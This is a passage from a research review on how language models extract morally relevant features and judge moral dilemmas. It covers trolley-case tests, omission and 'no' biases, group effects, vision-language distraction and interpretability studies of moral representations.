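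Kwon and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is "too accurate". It can be for a descriptive model, which aims to predict the judgements of people who have the wrong figure in mind. A prescriptive model should use the $600, because that is what the neighbour will have to pay. The fishing case is less clear, because the "correct" curve is only what the experimenters had in mind. A village that stops one hook short of ruin is taking a risk, and people who rate that outcome lower may be allowing for a miscount.

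### Features that come from the judgements

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, reverse the order and begin with the verdicts. They wrote 300 one-line stories, 50 each about euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for gain, stealing and illegal protest. A total of 101 participants answered "blame", "neutral" or "support", and each judged one set of 50, so about 17 people judged each story. Their program, COMETH, then takes three steps:

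1. A language model reduces each story to its main act, such as "performs euthanasia", and the program groups stories with similar acts.
2. Within each group, the program sorts the stories into contexts by how people judged them. A story joins an existing context if its split between blame, neutral and support is close enough, and otherwise it starts a new one.
3. A language model reads the sorted stories and names features that those in one context share, such as "explicit consent only". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every story, and the program learns how much each one counts.

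The wording of the prompt affects even the first step. When the prompt asked for a single word, one model summarised a doctor's euthanasia of a terminally ill patient as "administer".

COMETH's prediction matched the majority judgement for about 60% of stories, against about 30% when the same language models answered directly. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. The direct answers came from three open models, one of which often failed to give any of the permitted replies, while the largest scored about 45%. COMETH had also learned from the survey, so although it did better than these models, the twofold difference overstates its advantage.

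The example that Morlat and colleagues follow through the whole program shows how a correct verdict can rest on a wrong value for a variable. In the story, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The features marked as present include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker", but the story doesn't say that the stranger had a weapon or attacked anyone. Either the language model invented this detail, or it applied the label to the farmer, which would reverse the meaning of the feature. COMETH still put the story in the right context, one where most people support the act (the survey figures fit 10 people in support, 4 neutral and 3 who blamed the farmer), so a designer who checked only the verdicts would miss the error.

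### Severity without blame

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They wanted to know, among other things, whether people hold on to a judgement more firmly when more is at stake. To measure the stakes, they had a language model rate each post's severity from 1 to 7, using a scale with short descriptions of 1 ("trivial"), 3 ("moderate"), 5 ("serious") and 7 ("grave"). They told the model to "Rate the stakes, not the blame" and did not give it the forum's verdicts or the participants' answers.

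Chen and colleagues had the model rate each post three times and averaged the ratings. A post about someone who had a boyfriend's dog put down without telling him averaged 5.67. A designer could convert that score into fuzzy degrees by interpolating linearly between neighbouring words, which would make the case "serious" to degree 0.67 and "grave" to degree 0.33. But the score is fractional only because the three ratings differed (they must have been 5, 6 and 6), so the degrees would reflect variation in the model's ratings as well as how well each word fits.

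An earlier version of the prompt also asked for the type of harm, whether it was reversible, and how unevenly it fell on the people involved. Chen and colleagues dropped these questions because the answers mostly correlated with severity, and two of the labels for types of harm hardly varied. This was sensible, because no analysis can separate the effects of two variables that always change together. But a rule base might still need separate variables for severity and reversibility, since a rule that forbids permanent harm must apply to a minor scar and not to a serious but temporary illness, even if such cases are rare on Reddit.

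A separate prompt asked who was affected and whether any of them was vulnerable. Three people then labelled a sample of 50 posts, and compared pairs of posts for severity. Chen and colleagues scored the model, and each person, against the majority of the three:

| Label | Average person (F1) | Model (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is affected | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Anyone vulnerable | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| A child | 0.88 | 0.78 |
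| Which of two posts is more severe | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The comparison slightly favours the people, because each of them had a vote in the majority. Even so, the model clearly marked posts as showing vulnerability too often. It marked every post that the majority had marked, but only 56% of its marks matched the majority's. It marked 46% of all 135 posts. If the error rate in the sample holds for the rest, the majority would have marked only about 26%.

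The model gave the same vulnerability label all three times for 126 of the 135 posts, even though its labels were often wrong, so running the prompt again would not reveal the problem. One of the three people made the same kind of error, and only 63% of their marks matched the majority. Perhaps the model and this person had a wider idea of who is vulnerable, in which case a better definition would help.

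Models can also over-apply the most basic variable, whether something is a moral matter at all. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models and people labelled a collection of Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 4 found moral content in 63% of the comments that people had marked as having none, compared with 23% for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Claude missed only 7% of the comments that people had marked as moral.

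People also often disagree with one another. In *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of short conversations with moral labels. All the annotators agreed on only 26% of the conversations, and Liu and colleagues trained their models on those. This gives cleaner labels, but a program that does well on the clearest quarter of cases may do much worse on the rest. If a third of annotators call Nina's conduct "doing harm", a designer could also record the value as 0.33 and label it as a share of annotators.

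### Labels that contain the verdict

A language model told to "rate the stakes, not the blame" may not be able to separate the two fully. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models from several families rated stories for harm and for wrongness, and the two ratings rose together. This may be because worse harms usually are worse wrongs. But the models could also have learned from people's writing the loop that Schein and Gray describe, in which seeing harm in an act leads people to condemn it, and condemning it leads them to see more harm.

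One way to check severity ratings is to keep the harm constant and change only the blame. For example, a driver breaks a cyclist's leg because he is texting in one version of a story and because he has a heart attack in the other. The injury is the same, so the severity rating should be too. If the ratings differ, they reflect moral judgement as well as harm.

Morlat and colleagues tried to keep the verdict out of the features by telling the language model to name observable things and avoid evaluative words like "good", "bad", "justified" and "unfair". Yet the model still used "attacker", which conveys much the same judgement as "unjustified". A bigger problem is that the model named the features after reading stories that the program had already grouped by how people judged them. Morlat and colleagues tested the weights on stories they had held back, but those stories seem to have been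 in the groups when the model named the features. A fair test would use stories that played no part in either choosing the features or fitting the weights.

Liu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. They had a language model write out the reasoning that connects a remark to a moral judgement, and trained smaller models on the results. But the prompt already included the judgement and asked for an explanation of it. The explanation may therefore be a rationalisation, with features picked because they fit the judgement.

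### What the text leaves unsaid

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between what someone says and what is morally implied. Their example is the reply "some people are built that way". It could excuse a person's mistake, insult a group or state a fact about bodies, and a reader can tell which only from the question that came before it.

A story about an assault may also not mention whether the victim had agreed to a boxing match. Kwon and colleagues let GPT-4 write "n/a" for a feature that was unknown or did not apply, and their regression replaced it with the feature's average across the other stories. This lets the regression run, but it can produce odd values. If the stranger threatens Hank's son in one out of five of the other stories, a story with no information about a threat gets a value of 0.2 for that feature. Munneke and Szymanik's default rules would treat the threat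 as absent, which is closer to how people read, since a writer who knew of a threat to a child would be very unlikely to leave it out.

Readers can make that inference because stories written for experiments contain little irrelevant detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this "pre-highlighting". Writers cut the background, use verbs like "steal" and "save", and end on a question that presents the case as a dilemma, so much of the extraction is done before the program starts. Nearly 600 assessors compared pairs of answers about stories of this kind, and they judged four of six language models better than members of the public at picking out the morally relevant features.

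The researchers then wrote 12 new stories without the loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in. On these, three of the six models did worse than the public. The gap was modest, since the weakest model's result implies that assessors would prefer its list to the person's about 41% of the time. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers for each story. One of the three, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was still better than people at noticing what further information would help, which may be more useful than guessing well if a program has time to ask a question.

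Those models are old, and newer ones appear to do better. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that current models identify morally relevant facts at least as well as human experts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. The lists with and without distractions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.80 to 0.86, where the maximum is 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

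As Kilov and colleagues point out, stable lists need not be correct, because a model that gave the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score. The measure is probably also too coarse for the variables in a moral model. Two lists for Nina's story that differ only in "she dropped him" and "she let him fall" would score as almost identical, although one variable has changed value. The distractions also added text but never reworded the event. To test whether the extracted value depends on the event or the verb, a designer could write each story twice, once with each verb, and count how often the value changes.

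## How language models respond to the same variables

A language model can also give a moral verdict directly, without separate variables, and many current agents rely on one to do so. Such a model has no hand-written variable for doing harm or weight for using someone as a means. Its verdicts may still depend on these features, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe and argue about harm.

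Researchers change one feature of a story, keep the rest the same, and compare the model's answers. In one pair of stories, Ned needs the man on the loop to slow the train and Oscar doesn't. If a model answered that Oscar's act was permissible 60% of the time and Ned's 40%, the effect of using someone as a means would be −20 percentage points. Researchers can get these percentages by asking the model many times, or by reading the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. A probability of 0.4 for "yes" is the chance that the model will write "yes", which is different from a rating of how permissible the act is.

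### Borrowed stories and generated ones

An early test, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Two experts labelled the stories for five features: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent used personal force, whether the harm was avoidable, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent acted on the source of the danger or on the people it threatened. The effect of a feature was the average share of "yes" answers in stories that had it, minus the average in stories that didn't.

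People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but none of the models clearly showed this pattern. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4, like people, judged harm less acceptable when it involved personal force. Those two and Claude 1 were much more likely than the other models to permit a harm that would have happened anyway.

GPT-4 agreed with people best overall, matching their answer ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") for 42% of the stories. A program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%, because people were split on 29 of the 62 stories.

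The models showed no preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means, but this is only weak evidence that they ignored the distinction. Five features with two values each make 32 combinations, with about two stories for each, and the stories about means differed from the others in many ways. The models could also recognise features that they didn't weigh as people do. After seeing some examples, one of the older models named the right value of a feature 71% of the time.

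Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, wanted many more stories that were better matched. They drew a small causal model of a dilemma and had GPT-4 fill it in with 50 different situations, each in eight versions. In one situation, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will keep residents from using it for a while. In some versions, the residents lose the park only if Noor renovates it. In others, they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction. In the omission versions, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it.

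A hundred people judged ten of these situations. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on how permissible they found Noor's conduct, with the 95% interval:

| Change in the story | Effect on permissibility |
| --- | --- |
| The harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| The harm is avoidable, not inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) |
| The agent acts, instead of failing to prevent the harm | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) |

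GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 followed the human pattern in the first two rows, and neither clearly distinguished acting from failing to act. Fränken and colleagues say that people didn't either, but the interval in the last row excludes zero. People found acting slightly more permissible than failing to act, which is the opposite of omission bias. The extra character may be the reason, since failing to stop a colleague is not much like leaving a trolley alone.

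This looks like better evidence than MoCa's that language models are sensitive to means, but the two kinds of story may differ in other details. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both kinds at once, so the team had it write them separately. The stories also describe the causal role explicitly ("As a means to improve some of the park's facilities"), so a model could respond to that phrase without working out what depends on what.

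### Advice to do nothing, and a habit of saying no

Later studies found a marked omission bias in language models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that the bias is stronger in models than in people. According to a preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either gave advice on 22 realistic dilemmas or answered as if they were research participants. The comparison group was a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction.

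In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". Those models' advice therefore changed with the phrasing of the question even when the physical action was the same, which did not happen with people.

A model's tendency to answer no can easily be mistaken for omission bias. Suppose a model says yes to "Should the doctor switch off the ventilator?" 20% of the time, and yes to "Should the doctor leave the ventilator on?" 60% of the time. It favours switching off in 20% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would overestimate the model's reluctance to act. Averaging the two gives 30%, which still shows a preference for inaction, but a weaker one.

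This doesn't have to conflict with the finding about Noor. Cheung and colleagues asked what someone should do, whereas Fränken and colleagues asked about what someone had already done or failed to do. A model could advise everyone not to act and still judge those who act no more harshly than those who don't. In that case its omission bias would be a tendency to recommend inaction, and it might not distinguish between doing harm and allowing it.

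### The lever and the footbridge in 2025

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put the two classic trolley cases to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. They pressed any model that avoided choosing. In the first case, seven of the eight chose to throw the lever, and Mistral declined to choose. In the second, Gemini chose to push the man, giving as its reason that the numbers are the same in both cases. Mistral again declined, and the other six chose not to push. Claude's stated reason was that pushing would use a person as an instrument, and GPT-5's was that it would be direct, intentional killing.

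The models' proportions, seven in eight and one in eight, are close to the 89% and 11% of people who permitted the two acts in the study by Hauser and colleagues. But eight models that have learned from much the same text are not comparable to a sample of eight independent people. The two cases also differ in personal force. Before they answered, the models recognised the trolley problem, connected it to the right philosophical theories and described the standard controversies. Neuman and colleagues concede that such famous cases may call up "well-rehearsed summaries" rather than a fresh judgement. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

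### Models in groups

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and a team of language models may judge differently from its members alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate dilemmas on a seven-point scale, first alone and then after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. The copies had to work towards a shared judgement over six rounds of discussion.

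After group discussion, all six models rated sacrifices as more acceptable in "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. It did not significantly change ratings in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as the switch case. A developer who tests one model alone on the footbridge case could therefore underestimate how readily a group of copies would rate pushing as acceptable.

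In Keshmirian and colleagues' table of results, five of the six language models became more willing to harm someone for a greater good when they were in groups. This shift is well supported, and groups of people shift in the same direction. Rokosz and colleagues (2025) used the CNI model and attributed the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The cause in language models is much less clear and needs another study. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups of models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but in their table this measure fell significantly for three models and rose significantly for none.

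### When the dilemma is in a picture

Robots will often have to make moral judgements from what they see rather than from text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a program that generates dilemmas as text and as scenes in the style of a sandbox game, and can change each feature independently. They tested six vision-language models in three modes. In text mode, the model received a short description. In image mode, it received a picture of the scene with the description printed in it. In caption mode, it first wrote down what the picture showed and what the printed text said, then decided from what it had written.

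To test the models' sensitivity to numbers, the researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. In text mode, the chance that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 over this range. In image mode, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA 1.6, an older research model with little safety training, almost never acted in text mode but almost always acted in image mode, even when acting would kill ten people to save one.

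Images also weakened the models' tendency to avoid using someone as a means. In text mode, making the harm a means cut the odds that Llama would act by about a third. The reduction was smaller in caption mode, and in image mode making the harm a means raised the odds by about 6%. For GPT-4o-mini, it had no significant effect in text mode and made action more likely in image mode.

The characters' appearance mattered more in image mode than in caption mode. In trolley cases that varied both the numbers and the characters, the characters' profession, race and gender accounted for 58% of what drove Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions in caption mode and 95% in image mode. The share due to the numbers fell from about 22% to less than 5%.

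Yang and colleagues compare this to fast intuition overriding slow deliberation in people. They rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models couldn't read the printed text, because all six could copy it out with over 95% accuracy. But caption mode, unlike image mode, makes the model write down the facts before it decides, and this extra step could explain part of the difference. A useful control would be an image with the printed text on a blank background. If the numbers stopped affecting the models' decisions there too, the scene would not be the cause.

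The effect also varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed numbers more consistently across the three modes, and the larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one.

### Why researchers intervene inside a model

All these tests examine only the stories a model is given and the answers it produces. Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes in between. For example, they might find that one of its components is more active for stories about theft than for stories about the weather. This correlation doesn't show that the component influences the verdict, since removing it might leave the verdict unchanged.

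Researchers can test whether a component of a language model influences its verdict by removing the component's output, adding to it, or replacing it with the output the component produced for a different story. If removing the output changes the verdict, the verdict depended on it. A change after adding to the output shows only that the component can affect the verdict, because the model may not normally use it that way.

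Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) illustrate the gap between correlation and influence in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the output of ten of a model's components, whether a phrase was about morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. It was right 83% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but it did equally well with ten components chosen at random. The information is spread throughout the model, so finding it in one part is very little evidence of what that part does.

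### Moral content, norms in general and the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues' main question concerns the first of the four variables, whether something is a moral matter. A model that completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong" could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged by a norm of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

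To separate these, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, one better and one worse. Some pairs differ morally (comforting or mocking a crying child). Others differ in prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or evidence. A third group describes things, such as a harvest, rather than conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 were kept. Fourteen open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then completed each phrase with and without the word "morally".

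The components were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran each model on the worse phrase, but replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase. If this raises the model's score for mocking the child from −0.5 to −0.4, the head's effect is 0.1. The head's share is its effect divided by the total for all heads. The researchers had already used a separate set of phrases to pick ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers.

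On the new phrases, those ten heads were not specific to morality. The models used them to judge both mocking a child and forgetting a tent. The heads' share on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

The heads don't distinguish conduct from luck either. Some further pairs were about good or bad things that merely happen to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on breaches of prudence or manners.

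Yet the models do know which matters are moral. Asked to complete "is a matter of" after a few examples, all 14 favoured the category that the human raters had chosen for 81–92% of the phrases. In the eight smallest models, the researchers could also find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to moral words, and remove it or swap it for that of another norm. The table gives the share of the preference for the better phrase that disappeared after each intervention:

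| What the researchers changed | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten heads removed, phrase ends in "morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Ten heads removed, no "morally" | 18% | 21% |
| Direction for moral words removed or swapped | 2–11% in seven of eight models | Smaller or none |

Removing ten random heads caused a drop of only about 1%. Information that something is a moral matter therefore has some influence on the verdict, but much less than the general mechanism for judging things good or bad.

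Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's internal activity. An earlier search had found features that respond to moral phrases and not to neutral ones. Most of them turned out to detect the word "morally", so tests using only prompts with that word could have mistaken them for moral features. When the prompt ended in "is morally", these features were 70–99% as active for a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as for a moral phrase. They were nearly inactive for moral phrases without that ending.

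These models are fairly small and were completing short phrases. When they had to choose between two options labelled A and B, only about half were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. Agents mostly choose between options, so this exception may matter more for them than the main result does.

### Directions for care, loyalty and purity

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for finer distinctions within morality. Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into several types, and the study used care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each type, the researchers took a model's average internal activity on stories about it and subtracted the average on other stories. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, and new texts can be compared by how far along it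 they lie.

They did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and half were the versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. In every base model, all five directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled for the same concerns, though some of the lowest scores were only a little above 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others. In one Llama model the direction for care became much more distinct, while in a Qwen model of similar size all five became less distinct.

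Adding more of the care direction raised a model's score for care on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. This worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. The directions can therefore change the answers, which a correlation alone could not have established.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a structured moral geometry and are not merely engaged in "moral mimicry". They also conclude that the separate directions support a plural view of morality over the view of Schein and Gray, who trace moral judgement to perceived harm. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the separate directions could reflect separate topics. Someone who thinks that every wrong is a kind of harm can still tell a story about treason from a story about rotten food. The first conclusion has a similar weakness,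 since a model that mimicked moral judgement well would also need to distinguish the topics.

### Learned distinctions or familiar dilemmas

A language model that would pull the lever in the trolley problem but not push the man off the footbridge may have learned a general distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It may also be repeating a verdict that appeared many times in its training data. Most evaluations can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may be in newer models' training data, and more than half used artificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

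The two readings predict different results in unfamiliar cases. If a model has learned the distinction, it should apply it in stories that share only their causal structure with the trolley cases. Noor's park is a test of this kind, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 passed it, though with the help of the phrase "as a means to". The reverse test would keep the famous wording and change the structure. For instance, the large man on the bridge could be replaced with a shop dummy filled with sand, and a model that still refused to push it would be repeating a memorized answer.

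Another approach is to keep the facts the same and change only their presentation. The models did worse on these tests because their answers depended on whether "no" meant acting or refraining, and on whether the dilemma was presented as text or as an image. But this doesn't prove that they lack the distinction. Llama 3.2 clearly responded to the numbers in text, so it had learned something about numbers that it failed to use with images. People are inconsistent too, and even philosophers' verdicts depend on the order of the cases.

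The internal evidence counts against pure repetition, at least for the broad difference between better and worse conduct. Liga and colleagues found ten heads using one set of phrases, and the same heads also mattered for phrases not used in the search and for 400 one-sentence scenarios from another research team. In those scenarios, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%. A model that had only memorised verdicts would probably not depend so heavily on the same few heads across such varied material.

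Language models seem to have learned some general moral distinctions, but how much these affect their judgements depends heavily on how the case is presented. The evidence is strongest for numbers, weaker for the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, and weakest for the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In that last case, a general reluctance to recommend action could explain most of the results.

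Neither internal study examined those three variables, but a researcher could do so with the same method. The researcher would write pairs of train cases like Ned's and Oscar's, find the attention heads that carry the difference between the two verdicts, and remove them while the model judges similar pairs set in hospitals and on farms, none of which contain the word "means". Suppose the model then gave the same verdict on both cases in each hospital pair, but its verdicts still depended on how many patients lived. That would show that the original model had a working representation of using someone as a means. If only the verdicts about trains changed, the model would have learned something specific to trolley cases.
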